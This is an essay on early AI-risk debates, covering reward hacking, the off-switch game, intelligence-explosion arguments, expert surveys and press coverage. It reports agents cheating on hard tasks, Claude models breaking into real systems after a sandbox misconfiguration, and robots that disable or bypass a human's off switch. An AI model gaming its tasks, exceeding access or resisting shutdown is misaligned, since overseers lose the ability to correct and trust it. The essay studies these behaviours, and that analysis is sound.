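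Later events have given more support to Russell's warning about expert denials, but he did not foresee how fast AI would progress either. In 2016, when Etzioni asked when superintelligence would arrive, Russell answered "more than 25 years", meaning after 2041, though his argument for starting work early did not depend on it arriving soon.

### Whether the early research was useful

Fast progress does not prove that safety research in 2014–2017 was worth doing. It could have come too early to help, as most of Szilard's efforts apparently did.

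The best evidence that starting early helped is a method from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike, Brown and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. People watched pairs of short clips of a program's behaviour and chose the better one. A second program learned to predict their choices, and the first trained to earn a high score from it. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, although nobody had written a formula for a good one. OpenAI later used the same basic method to train ChatGPT. Russell had wanted machines to learn what people value by observing how people behave, and this was a simpler way to pursue the same aim.

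The method was only a partial success as preparation for more dangerous systems. It made language models much more useful, which probably helped speed up the industry. It also rewards a model for answers that people approve of, and people sometimes approve of bad answers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described this type of failure as reward hacking in 2016, and researchers still have no general solution to it.

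Other early work has had less obvious use. Orseau and Armstrong's proofs about interrupting a robot, for example, have played little visible part in making language models safe. The research that lasted best was on systems people could already build and test. Ng might have called it ordinary engineering and said it did not count against his argument. But some of the people who did it were also thinking about larger risks from AI. Shane Legg, who co-wrote "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", had called AI his number one risk for the century six years earlier.

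## Whether danger needs a machine with a will, or a sudden leap

Two other objections depended much less on when advanced AI might arrive. Some critics thought that a machine could not threaten humanity unless it wanted something for itself, and that machines want nothing. Others thought that no machine could quickly become far more intelligent than people, because hard problems stay hard even for a very clever machine. The first objection mostly did not address the argument it was meant to answer. The second is better, but it is a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion, and machines might surpass people without one.

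### The exchange on Edge

On 11 November 2014, Robohub published Brooks's essay on AI as a tool without "intent". Three days later, Edge published Lanier's essay on the myth of AI, followed by a series of comments.

Lanier asked readers to imagine a cheap assassination drone that anyone could make on a 3-D printer. In one scenario, teenagers or terrorists print swarms of them, and in another, an AI program takes over the printers and does the same. People die either way, so Lanier thought the real problem was the "actuator", the part that acts on the physical world. He thought society would have to stop killer drones from spreading regardless of who or what controlled them, and that talk of AI distracted people from that political problem.

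Steven Pinker thought the pessimists were projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines. He argued that natural selection had made some men want to dominate others, but that intelligence is only a means of reaching goals, and "being smart is not the same as wanting something". The writer Kevin Kelly could not see what a machine would gain by making its own program unalterable. He added that, as far as he could tell, no AI had yet made a decision its creators regretted.

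Muehlhauser replied in MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"*. He agreed with Pinker that intelligence and goals are separate, but said that domination could help a machine achieve some other goal. For example, a machine built to calculate as many digits of pi as possible could calculate more with more computers, and people might switch it off, so taking the computers and getting rid of the people would both serve its goal. He answered Kelly similarly, arguing that keeping its present goal fixed helps a machine achieve it, because the machine will stop working towards that goal if somebody changes it. He cited Knight Capital as an example of a decision that the creators regretted.

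Pinker and Muehlhauser were therefore arguing about different claims. Pinker denied that a machine would want power for its own sake, a claim Muehlhauser had never made. But Muehlhauser overstated his case when he wrote that "taking over the world is a really good idea" for almost any goal a superhuman AI could have. The example of pi suits his argument unusually well because the digits never end. A machine that had to find only the first million digits and then stop would have little reason to take over the world. Muehlhauser mentioned such limited goals only in passing and referred readers to a chapter of Bostrom's book.

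Muehlhauser and Lanier also failed to address each other's arguments. Muehlhauser compared Lanier's view to saying that humans rule the planet because of their hands and not their intelligence. Lanier had imagined a program that used the drones exactly as terrorists would, but MIRI worried about a program that plans much better than any terrorist. Lanier's practical advice still holds, since even a brilliant planner can do less damage without drones.

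The same misunderstanding appeared two months later, when Edge published nearly 200 short essays on machines that think. MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* collects extracts from the computer scientists. Roger Schank wrote that people need not worry about a household robot forming a union, because computers do not have human needs and nobody would have a reason to build them in. This does not answer Omohundro, who repeated in his own essay that a machine would resist being turned off so that it could finish its task.

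The philosopher John Searle went further than Schank. Reviewing Bostrom's book, he argued that a machine without consciousness has no real motives and so could not set out to destroy anybody. MIRI replied with an example about Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It argued that somebody trapped on a giant chessboard, where a robotic knight might crush them, would care which moves Deep Blue made, not whether it was "really" playing chess.

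MIRI also spelled out what Bostrom's argument does assume. It assumes that faulty code can affect the real world, and that it is possible to build something like Deep Blue that acts on the physical world instead of a chessboard. The least obvious assumption is that the fault would leave the machine very good at doing the wrong thing, whereas most programming errors make a program crash or do nothing useful.

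### The boat race

OpenAI researchers found a small example of this in 2016. They were using rewards to train a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish the course quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress. The researchers assumed a high score would mean a good race.

The program found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing each lap to reach them just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way round the track and never finished the race. Yet it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, according to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016).

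The boat pursued its mistaken objective competently, and nobody had programmed it to dislike racing. The example therefore supports the claim that a machine can go badly wrong without a will of its own. It is not evidence that a machine would resist correction, because the program could act only inside the game and had no information that anyone might stop it. A critic could also call the behavior an ordinary bug. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who wrote the post, suggested some ordinary remedies, such as having the program copy human players, most of whom try to finish the race.

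### The off-switch game

LeCun had told Tech Insider that a machine would not have a drive for self-preservation unless people built one into it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cited the interview as an example of the claim that, without such programming, an AI has no reason to resist being switched off. In that November 2016 paper, Russell and three colleagues at Berkeley tested the claim with a mathematical model.

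The game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot has a plan and can do one of three things. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the off switch. It can propose the plan and let the human either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth nothing to anyone. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, but it may not know exactly what that is.

Suppose, in a made-up example, that a robot estimates its plan has a three-quarters chance of gaining its owner 4 points and a one-quarter chance of losing the owner 8. If the robot acts at once, the expected gain is 3 − 2 = 1 point. If it waits, an owner who knows which case is true will allow the good plan and stop the bad one, so the expected gain is ¾ × 4 = 3 points. Leaving the switch alone is therefore worth 2 more points to the robot.

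A second robot is certain that the plan is worth exactly 1 point. The owner would allow the plan, so this robot expects 1 point whether it waits or not. It gains nothing from the switch, and if the owner sometimes makes the wrong decision, waiting lowers the robot's expected score.

| What the robot believes | Acts at once | Waits; owner never errs | Waits; owner errs 1 time in 10 | Waits; owner errs half the time |
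|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan is certainly worth 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| The plan is worth 4 (three-quarters chance) or −8 (one-quarter) | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The certain robot does better by disabling the switch if the owner might ever make a mistake, while the uncertain robot should keep it unless the owner is wrong more than 40 percent of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general version. If the owner never errs, the gain from waiting equals either the benefit the robot expects from the cases where the plan is good or the harm it expects from the cases where the plan is bad, whichever is smaller. In the example these are 3 and 2, so the gain is 2. If the robot is sure the plan is good, the expected harm is zero and so is the gain.

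This counters LeCun's claim, at least within the model, because the robot that is certain of its goal has a reason to disable the switch even though it has no fear of death or instinct to survive. But the result also fits LeCun's view that engineers can choose what a machine cares about, because the uncertain robot behaves well by design.

However, a robot that is too unsure of what its owner wants will be safe but not very useful, and it loses more of its usefulness when it has more actions to choose from. Some machines also should not defer to everyone. The researchers gave the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off.

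### When the machine is wrong about people

The proof assumes that the human is fairly good at judging the plan, that asking the human has no downside, and that there is only one decision to make. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledged that the robot in their game can learn about the human's wishes only from what the human does with the switch. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch first, find out what people want, and then decide for itself whether to go ahead.

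The most serious objection is about programming errors. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) described a machine that can choose a safe action worth 1 point or a risky one that gains 2 points half the time and loses 50 the other half. One machine in ten has a plus sign where there should be a minus, so it calculates a gain of 54 points instead of a loss of 50. This machine is still uncertain which case it is in, but both cases now look better than the safe action, so it takes the risk and ignores an order to shut down on the way. The 50-point loss happens in only 5 percent of games, but that averages to 2.5 points per game. Since the most that anyone can win is 2, no instructions from the human can make the game worth playing.

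Carey then gave the machine a fixed rule to shut down when told. With this rule the human can expect 0.9 points by asking for the safe action and pressing the button if the machine disobeys. This too fails if the machine can find a route to its goal that avoids the button. But it is hard to dispute Carey's main point that people need an off switch most when everything else has failed, so the switch should not depend on everything else being right. He wanted engineers to look for systems that would shut down as long as one small, carefully checked part worked.

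Researchers also disagreed about whether a machine should ever overrule a mistaken order to shut down. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), some considered this a feature, while Carey considered it a bug. Overruling the order is useful if a toddler gave it, but harmful if the person who gave it has noticed a fault that the machine can't see. A faulty machine may not be able to tell these cases apart.

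Russell later helped to find another weakness. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) dropped the assumption that the human knows everything the machine knows. In one example, an assistant has code that would delete a user's unwanted files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

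| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (it crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which earns an average of 1 point. The average rises to 1.75 points if the assistant asks only about the newer code and runs the older code without asking, since that code can at worst fail harmlessly. The best policy therefore bypasses the user half the time, even though the assistant has the right goal and the user is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues also showed that giving the human more information can make the machine defer less.

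The off-switch game is therefore best understood as a proof that a machine could have a good reason to accept correction. The practical problem is training a machine to have the right kind of uncertainty, and the proof does not show that engineers know how to do this.

### How current systems misbehave

By 2026 evaluators had much better evidence than the example of the boat going in circles. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using inside their own companies. About 16 percent of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating, according to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), which summarizes the report. Because this figure covers only successes on hard tasks, it is weak evidence of how often agents cheat in everyday work. According to the same summary, the agents could plausibly have begun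 to operate without permission on a small scale, but could not have made such an operation hard to shut down.

METR (2026) grades such incidents on how deceptive the agent was and how far it "knowingly" went beyond what the user intended. Neither scale requires an agent to be conscious or to hate anyone. The second scale is also relevant to Pinker's and Brooks's argument that a clever machine would understand what people meant, because an agent that knowingly oversteps has understood and gone ahead anyway.

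Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as serious. The models were carrying out a hacking exercise that people had given them, which is enough to explain the break-ins without a wish to escape. The incidents support Russell's view that pursuing an assigned task can be enough to cause harm. They also support Lanier, since the same models on a properly isolated computer could not have reached anyone.

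All this is weaker evidence for the larger claim about survival and resources. A model can cheat on a test because cheating earned rewards in training, without any plan to stay switched on or gain power. Kelly's remark that no AI had made a decision its creators regretted was doubtful in 2014 and is plainly out of date now. Muehlhauser's claim that almost any goal would lead a superhuman machine to take over remains untested, because nobody has a machine that could take over.

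Anthropic's estimate of the danger has risen slightly. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models at "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 the company raised its rating from "very low" to "low", as a commentator noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic begins its argument by claiming that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. It acknowledges, as a limitation, that this ability may be greater than it believes or could change suddenly as models get larger.

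Three METR researchers reviewed that argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and used only that report as evidence. Anthropic could have blocked or censored the review but did neither.

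Brooks and Etzioni expected AI to be safe because a tool has no purposes of its own. METR's reviewers relied instead on the limits of what the models can do, and the models are becoming more capable.

### Whether hard problems would stop a runaway

Littman objected to the idea of an intelligence explosion because even enormously faster computers could not solve many important problems. Peter Norvig, Russell's textbook co-author, made a similar point in his Edge essay, which MIRI quotes. He thought I. J. Good had treated intelligence as "a monolithic superpower". Norvig had recently spent an hour reading and thinking about the Middle East without finding a solution, and he doubted that a mind a thousand times as fast would have found one either. He also appealed to complexity theory, as Littman had.

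The usual reply is that a machine can be dangerous without perfect solutions if its solutions are better than people's, since people cannot solve these problems perfectly either. Nobody has worked out perfect play in chess, and the number of possible games is far too large for any computer to search, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov because it only had to play better than he did. MIRI wrote that a self-improving program could substantially outpace people in science and planning "long before" its improvements began to bring diminishing returns. It gave no evidence about where they would begin, but the logic is sound. Norvig's example of peace in the Middle East is also less reassuring than it looks, because peace needs the agreement of many people, which a machine pursuing its own objective might not need.

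This reply defends the possibility of superintelligence, but not of an intelligence explosion. Whether improvement keeps accelerating depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose the first doubling of machines' ability to do AI research takes one year, each doubling makes the research go twice as fast, and each doubling needs more work than the last.

| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Second doubling takes | Five doublings take | Ten doublings take |
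|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 9 months | 3.1 years | 3.8 years |
| Twice as much | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
| 3 times as much | 18 months | 13 years | 113 years |

In the top row each doubling comes faster than the last, and any number of them together take no more than four years. This is the curve LeCun thought impossible, and some physical limit would have to stop it eventually. In the middle row progress is exponential, and in the bottom row it slows down. Complexity theory shows that some kinds of work get harder very quickly, which makes the top row less likely. But it doesn't establish which row describes AI research, where approximate answers are often good enough. Even in the bottom row machines become 32 times as capable in 13 years, though people would have more time to notice and correct problems.

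Thomas Dietterich's Edge essay set out the steps more concretely. A system would have to run experiments, discover ways of simplifying hard problems, design new algorithms and hardware, and then give its creations the freedom and resources to do the same. He knew of no system that had done all this. He thought only the last step was dangerous, and that people could prevent it by limiting the resources of each new system, which he said engineers do "every day" when they test devices.

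AI now does much of the work in Dietterich's first three steps. It writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. In its November 2026 study of time horizons, METR also found that models usually match or beat skilled people on its coding and optimisation tasks. This is strong evidence against the view that complexity theory prevents machines from overtaking people at such work. Dietterich also seems to have been too confident about the last step. Companies give agents more freedom because it makes them more useful, and in Anthropic's security tests a simple configuration mistake defeated the intended limit.

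There is less evidence of a runaway. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The tasks were too easy to show the upper limit of the model's ability, but the model sometimes misread detailed instructions, and it made poor choices about what to measure on an open-ended research problem. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. By November METR was less comfortable. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

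METR has also measured a steady doubling in what models can do, which looks most like the middle row of the table. But companies were spending far more on computers and staff at the same time, so the trend does not show how much of the progress came from AI improving AI. METR tried to measure this directly at one company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it.

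## What most AI researchers believed: the dispute over the numbers

Both sides claimed that the experts agreed with them. In 2015 their evidence was mostly lists of names. In 2016 they argued over surveys, which are better evidence, but the most disputed one did not include a question about danger.

### The lists of spring 2015

In May 2015 Ramez Naam, a writer who had managed AI researchers for many years, noted that Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates were not AI researchers. In *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, he quoted Etzioni, Littman, LeCun and Ng, who all thought the fears were misplaced, and no researcher who disagreed. He added that nobody had much reason to build a machine with a will of its own, since nobody wants, for example, a self-driving car that might ask for a raise.

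Scott Alexander wrote his list on Slate Star Codex in reply to Naam and to similar articles, which he thought kept quoting the same few sceptics. Besides the ten living researchers, it included Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Strong statements about a "near-term singularity" were enough to qualify, so the list could include people who expected superintelligence but did not fear it. One was Hans Moravec, a former robotics professor at Carnegie Mellon University, who expected machines to surpass people by 2050 and welcomed them as humanity's evolutionary heirs.

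Alexander did not want readers to settle the matter by counting names. He argued that the two camps differed over when to start preparing for human-level AI, not over when it would arrive. He pointed out that Bostrom and Muehlhauser both expected it later than the average scientist in a recent survey. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague, had predicted a later date than anyone else in his own collection of predictions. Alexander joked that the camps hardly differed even about preparation, since both wanted a couple of bright people to start work and nobody to panic.

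This describes some of the sceptics well. LeCun had said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, "we still need to think about it", and he wanted panels on AI ethics like those biologists had set up before genetic engineering was common. Horvitz told the American broadcaster NPR that the stakes justified some effort even if the chance was small. Ng also fits the thesis but not the joke, because he thought it was too early for anyone to do useful work.

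Etzioni and Littman fit less well. Etzioni thought that a clever computer would not form goals of its own, and Littman thought that an intelligence explosion contradicted computer science. Neither objection depended on how soon human-level AI would arrive. Alexander partly conceded the point at the end of his essay, writing that there were "very serious differences" over how quickly people needed to act. He thought these differences depended mostly on whether AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to prepare, and he saw little evidence that most researchers with opinions had understood that possibility.

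### Etzioni asks the Fellows

Early in 2016 AAAI invited Bostrom to speak at its annual conference in Phoenix. Vincent Conitzer, a Duke University computer scientist who was there, wrote in *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that no speaker in recent memory had been more controversial. He reported that some researchers complained on social media that the invitation gave Bostrom credibility he did not deserve. Others called for open minds, but Conitzer saw none of them endorse Bostrom's ideas. In a panel afterwards, Etzioni got a laugh by saying that the talk had contained no data, though he quickly added that this was inherent in the problem. Conitzer assumed that most of the field shrugged and went back to work.

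In early March Etzioni ran his own anonymous survey, which AAAI sent to 193 of its Fellows. AAAI honours Fellows for significant contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years. The survey had one question, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. It gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, mentioned him and his book, and asked when "we will achieve Superintelligence". Eighty Fellows (41 percent) replied.

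| Answer | Share of replies | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results that September in MIT Technology Review. He combined the last two groups (74 of the 80) and wrote that for 92.5 percent of respondents superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". The headline and subtitle went further. According to the subtitle, few experts believed AI was a threat to humanity. That conclusion follows from the dates only if nothing more than 25 years away can be a threat.

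Etzioni's article, *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*, was milder than its headline. He included "the potential risk of superintelligence" in a list of valid concerns and admitted that surveys have limited scientific value. He also named some of the 44 Fellows who had chosen to identify themselves, including Geoffrey Hinton, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig, but did not say how any of them had answered.

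### Dafoe and Russell's reply

Stuart Russell, who had answered the survey, was annoyed to be counted among the experts who saw no threat. In their reply, Allan Dafoe and Russell made three main objections. First, Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat to humanity. Second, an expert can think that superintelligence is more than 25 years away and still think it dangerous, just as people worry about climate change decades ahead. Third, Russell had answered "more than 25 years", which was also what Bostrom's published views implied.

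These objections show that the results don't support the headline. A sceptic who expected superintelligence in 500 years would have ticked the same box as Russell, who wanted the field to start work immediately. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that the same results could have supported the headline that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable, since 60 of the 80 had given some kind of date.

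The form also had no place for the Fellows to say how sure they were. Suppose each of the 54 who ticked "more than 25 years" thought superintelligence had a 20 percent chance of arriving sooner, the six who expected it sooner were 60 percent confident, and the 20 who answered "never" were certain. Their average estimate of the chance of superintelligence within 25 years would then be 18 percent, although only 7.5 percent of the Fellows had ticked a box for it.

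Dafoe and Russell also rejected Etzioni's complaint that gloomy predictions often ignore AI's benefits. They wrote that nuclear engineers who study meltdowns are not ignoring the benefits of cheap electricity.

Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous Fellow who called Bostrom the "Donald Trump" of AI, and said that Bostrom had accepted an apology by email. He agreed with Dafoe and Russell that scientists should use data to assess AI risk and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He also said that his own article had offered "unique data" on the subject, but he did not explain how a question about dates could show what the Fellows thought about danger.

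### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Dafoe and Russell said that Bostrom, unlike Etzioni, had asked the right people about the threat. They wrote that he had surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers, and that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

The survey was smaller and more mixed than this suggests. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom questioned four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked when machines would match or beat the typical person at most human jobs. They then asked people to assume that such machines would exist at some point, and to divide 100 percent among five possible effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The dates below are medians and the chances are averages.

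| Group | Asked | Replied | Even chance of such machines by | Chance of "on balance bad" | Chance of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2048 | 17% | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2040 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 (10%) | 2050 | 13% | 6% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2050 | 13% | 8% |
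| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2040 | 13% | 18% |

Only 29 of the most cited researchers replied, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people. On average, they put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 21 percent. This fits Dafoe and Russell's claim but does not confirm it, since the average would be the same if six people were certain of a bad outcome and 23 thought it impossible. Dafoe and Russell may have used the individual answers, which Müller and Bostrom put online.

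Their claim about dates is easier to confirm. The typical researcher in the most cited group expected an even chance of human-level machines by 2050 and an even chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that. Someone with that view would have chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, where Dafoe was a research associate, reported that Dafoe and Russell had compared the two surveys in more detail and concluded that their results were similar.

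Both sides described Müller and Bostrom's survey selectively. Etzioni complained that it relied on data from Greece, but he did not mention the most cited researchers, while Dafoe and Russell mentioned only them. The choice of group matters because people at the AGI conferences, who gave 42 percent of the replies, thought an existential catastrophe about three times as likely as the most cited researchers did. Müller and Bostrom had also organised or hosted the conferences from which they recruited two of the four groups.

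The people who did not reply are a bigger problem. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI research for decades, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire" and called it a waste of time. If many sceptics did the same, the survey exaggerates how worried researchers were. Müller and Bostrom tried to check this by pressing 28 people who had not replied, but got only three more answers. In the most cited group, the 29 researchers who replied put the chance of catastrophe at 8 percent on average. If the other 71 would have said 2 percent on average, the figure for all 100 would be about 4 percent. If they would have said 15 percent, it would be about 13.

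Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, criticised Müller and Bostrom's survey for including so few leading experts and Etzioni's for its ambiguous question. In early 2017 he put Müller and Bostrom's question about dates to 200 authors from two leading AI conferences and 101 robotics experts. The typical AI author expected an even chance of human-level machines by 2061, and the typical robotics expert by 2065. Walsh also asked 548 readers of a news website, whose typical answer was 2039, almost the same as the 2040 from Müller and Bostrom's full sample. Etzioni was therefore probably right that mainstream researchers expected human-level AI later than Bostrom's figures suggested, though Walsh had not asked about danger either.

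In 2016, Katja Grace and her colleagues sent a survey to 1,634 researchers from major AI conferences, and 352 replied. The typical respondent put the chance that human-level AI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" at 5 percent, assuming it was eventually built, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). After reading a description of Russell's argument, 70 percent of respondents said that it identified at least a moderately important problem. But 63 percent thought that working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and only about 8 percent thought it more valuable, according to a later essay on Slate Star Codex. Most respondents thus accepted that there was a problem but did not think it was urgent, so Alexander's thesis about when to prepare fits them better than it fits some of the sceptics he was answering.

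### Opinion since 2023

The most quoted figure still comes from a larger survey that Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, ran in 2023. Asked about the chance of future AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", 1,321 researchers gave a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used these answers as the human benchmark for 241 AI models' answers to the same question.

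The median and the mean differ so much because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. Ten researchers who answered 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 percent would have a median of 5 and a mean of 16.3. Someone could accurately report these answers either to reassure the public, by saying that at least half of the researchers put the risk at 5 percent or less, or to alarm it, by saying that the average answer was about one in six.

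Critics objected to the question itself. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that asking people for the probability of extinction encourages them to take the idea seriously. AI Impacts replied in its *FAQ* that it had randomly assigned respondents different versions of the question, and that every version produced a median of 5 or 10 percent. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on one particular phrase, but it does not fully answer the critics. Every version asked for a probability of disaster, and people who have never thought about a disaster may give a small number to be polite.

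The wording of the questions strongly affected the answers in the 2016 survey. When Grace and colleagues asked some researchers how long it would take to reach an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median answer was 40 years. When they asked others for the chance of this within 40 years, the median was 30 percent, not the 50 percent implied by the first answer. A third version asked about particular jobs first and then about all jobs, and the wait for an even chance rose to 90 years. The longer wait makes little sense, because a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. The researchers probably had no settled forecasts and worked out their answers when asked.

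In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers to answer the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, rather than to estimate probabilities. Only about 3 percent named existential risk, according to *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The most common worry was malicious use, at almost 11 percent, followed by misuse and misinformation. Asked about AI as a whole, 54 percent said it had more benefits than risks, 33 percent said the two were about equal and 9 percent said it had more risks (Tech Brew, 2025).

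The 3 percent does not contradict the 5 percent from 2023, though O'Donovan and colleagues presented it as a correction to the attention that existential risk gets. The 3 percent is the share of respondents who worry about extinction most, while the 5 percent is how likely a typical respondent thinks extinction or something similar is. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The 3 percent also depends on how the team sorted the answers, because they had separate categories for "alignment and control", "advanced AI" and "disempowerment". Including these could raise the total to as much as 10 percent, about the same as for malicious use, although some answers may have fallen into more than one category.

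The London survey is also already dated, since researchers answered it before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. There are signs that concern has grown since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. But this question was about policy, and a researcher could want a slowdown because of jobs or cyberattacks without expecting extinction.

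Lists of names have also come back, much longer than those of 2015. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatures show that support for such preparations is common enough inside the companies for people to express it openly, but not what the employees who didn't sign think.

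Surveys that most people ignore have a similar weakness. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people and analysed 4,260 replies, or about 4 percent. The response rate they reported, 7.6 percent, includes everyone who started the questionnaire. They acknowledged that people who want to answer such questions are unlikely to represent the whole field. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* is an extreme example of how much self-selection might matter. Before the event, which was about existential risk, attendees gave a median answer of about 50 percent to nearly the same question that AI researchers had answered with 5 percent. Self-selection explains only part of the gap, because the attendees were not AI researchers as a group and answered more than two years later. In a survey of researchers, self-selection could skew the results in either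 direction, because people who fear extinction may be keener to reply, but so may people who are tired of the subject and want to say so.

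## The quarrel with Terminator headlines

Researchers who disagreed about whether AI could threaten humanity often agreed that the press covered the subject badly. They objected to film stills beside research news, to headlines that presented calls for more study as alarms, and to the phrase "killer robots", which journalists used for both weapons and superintelligence. They had some very good examples, but a study of thirty years of New York Times articles found much more optimism about AI than pessimism, so the worst headlines were not typical of at least one major newspaper.

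### Coverage of the open letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of January 2015 called for research on how to gain AI's benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls", and used no darker language than that. The day after the letter was published, Statt (2015) opened a report for the technology site CNET, *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", while conceding that nobody could build one for decades. Further down, the report quoted the letter's recommendation of "expanded research" on making AI robust and beneficial.

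The BBC News headline, *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, was close to the opposite of that recommendation, since the signatories had not promised to rein in anything. The article itself was more accurate and covered job losses and the need for safeguards when AI runs a country's infrastructure. But it ended with Hawking's warning about the end of the human race, which came from an interview the month before, not from the letter.

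Other outlets went further. Gizmodo headlined its report on the call for research *How AI Could Ruin Humanity, According to Smart Humans*, and IFLScience wrote in a picture caption that leading thinkers wanted to act now "to prevent the creation of terminators". Griffin (2015) summarized the letter soberly for The Independent in *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others call for research to avoid dangers*, but the newspaper put a still from the film *I, Robot* above the article. Some reports were calm, such as CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*. *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) was also measured, though its picture showed a humanoid robot, which was not the subject of the letter.

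Popular Science attacked this coverage the same week, pointing out that neither CNET nor the BBC had quoted anybody who worked on the letter. Bart Selman, who had worked on it, told the magazine that the popular press "goes for this really extreme angle of superintelligence", which was "not that big of a worry for us". He was more concerned about problems such as a mortgage company's learning system breaking privacy law by digging too deeply into an applicant's data. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, was alarmed that reporters had written almost exclusively about superintelligence. She said the organisers had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible people.

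The magazine's writer then made the opposite mistake, telling readers that journalists "are lying to you" and presenting superintelligence as a question for a few theorists. Soon after the article appeared, Musk announced his $10 million gift for safety research and spoke of outcomes from which civilisation might not recover. The writer added an update admitting that the article had underplayed the institute's interest in acting on superintelligence straight away.

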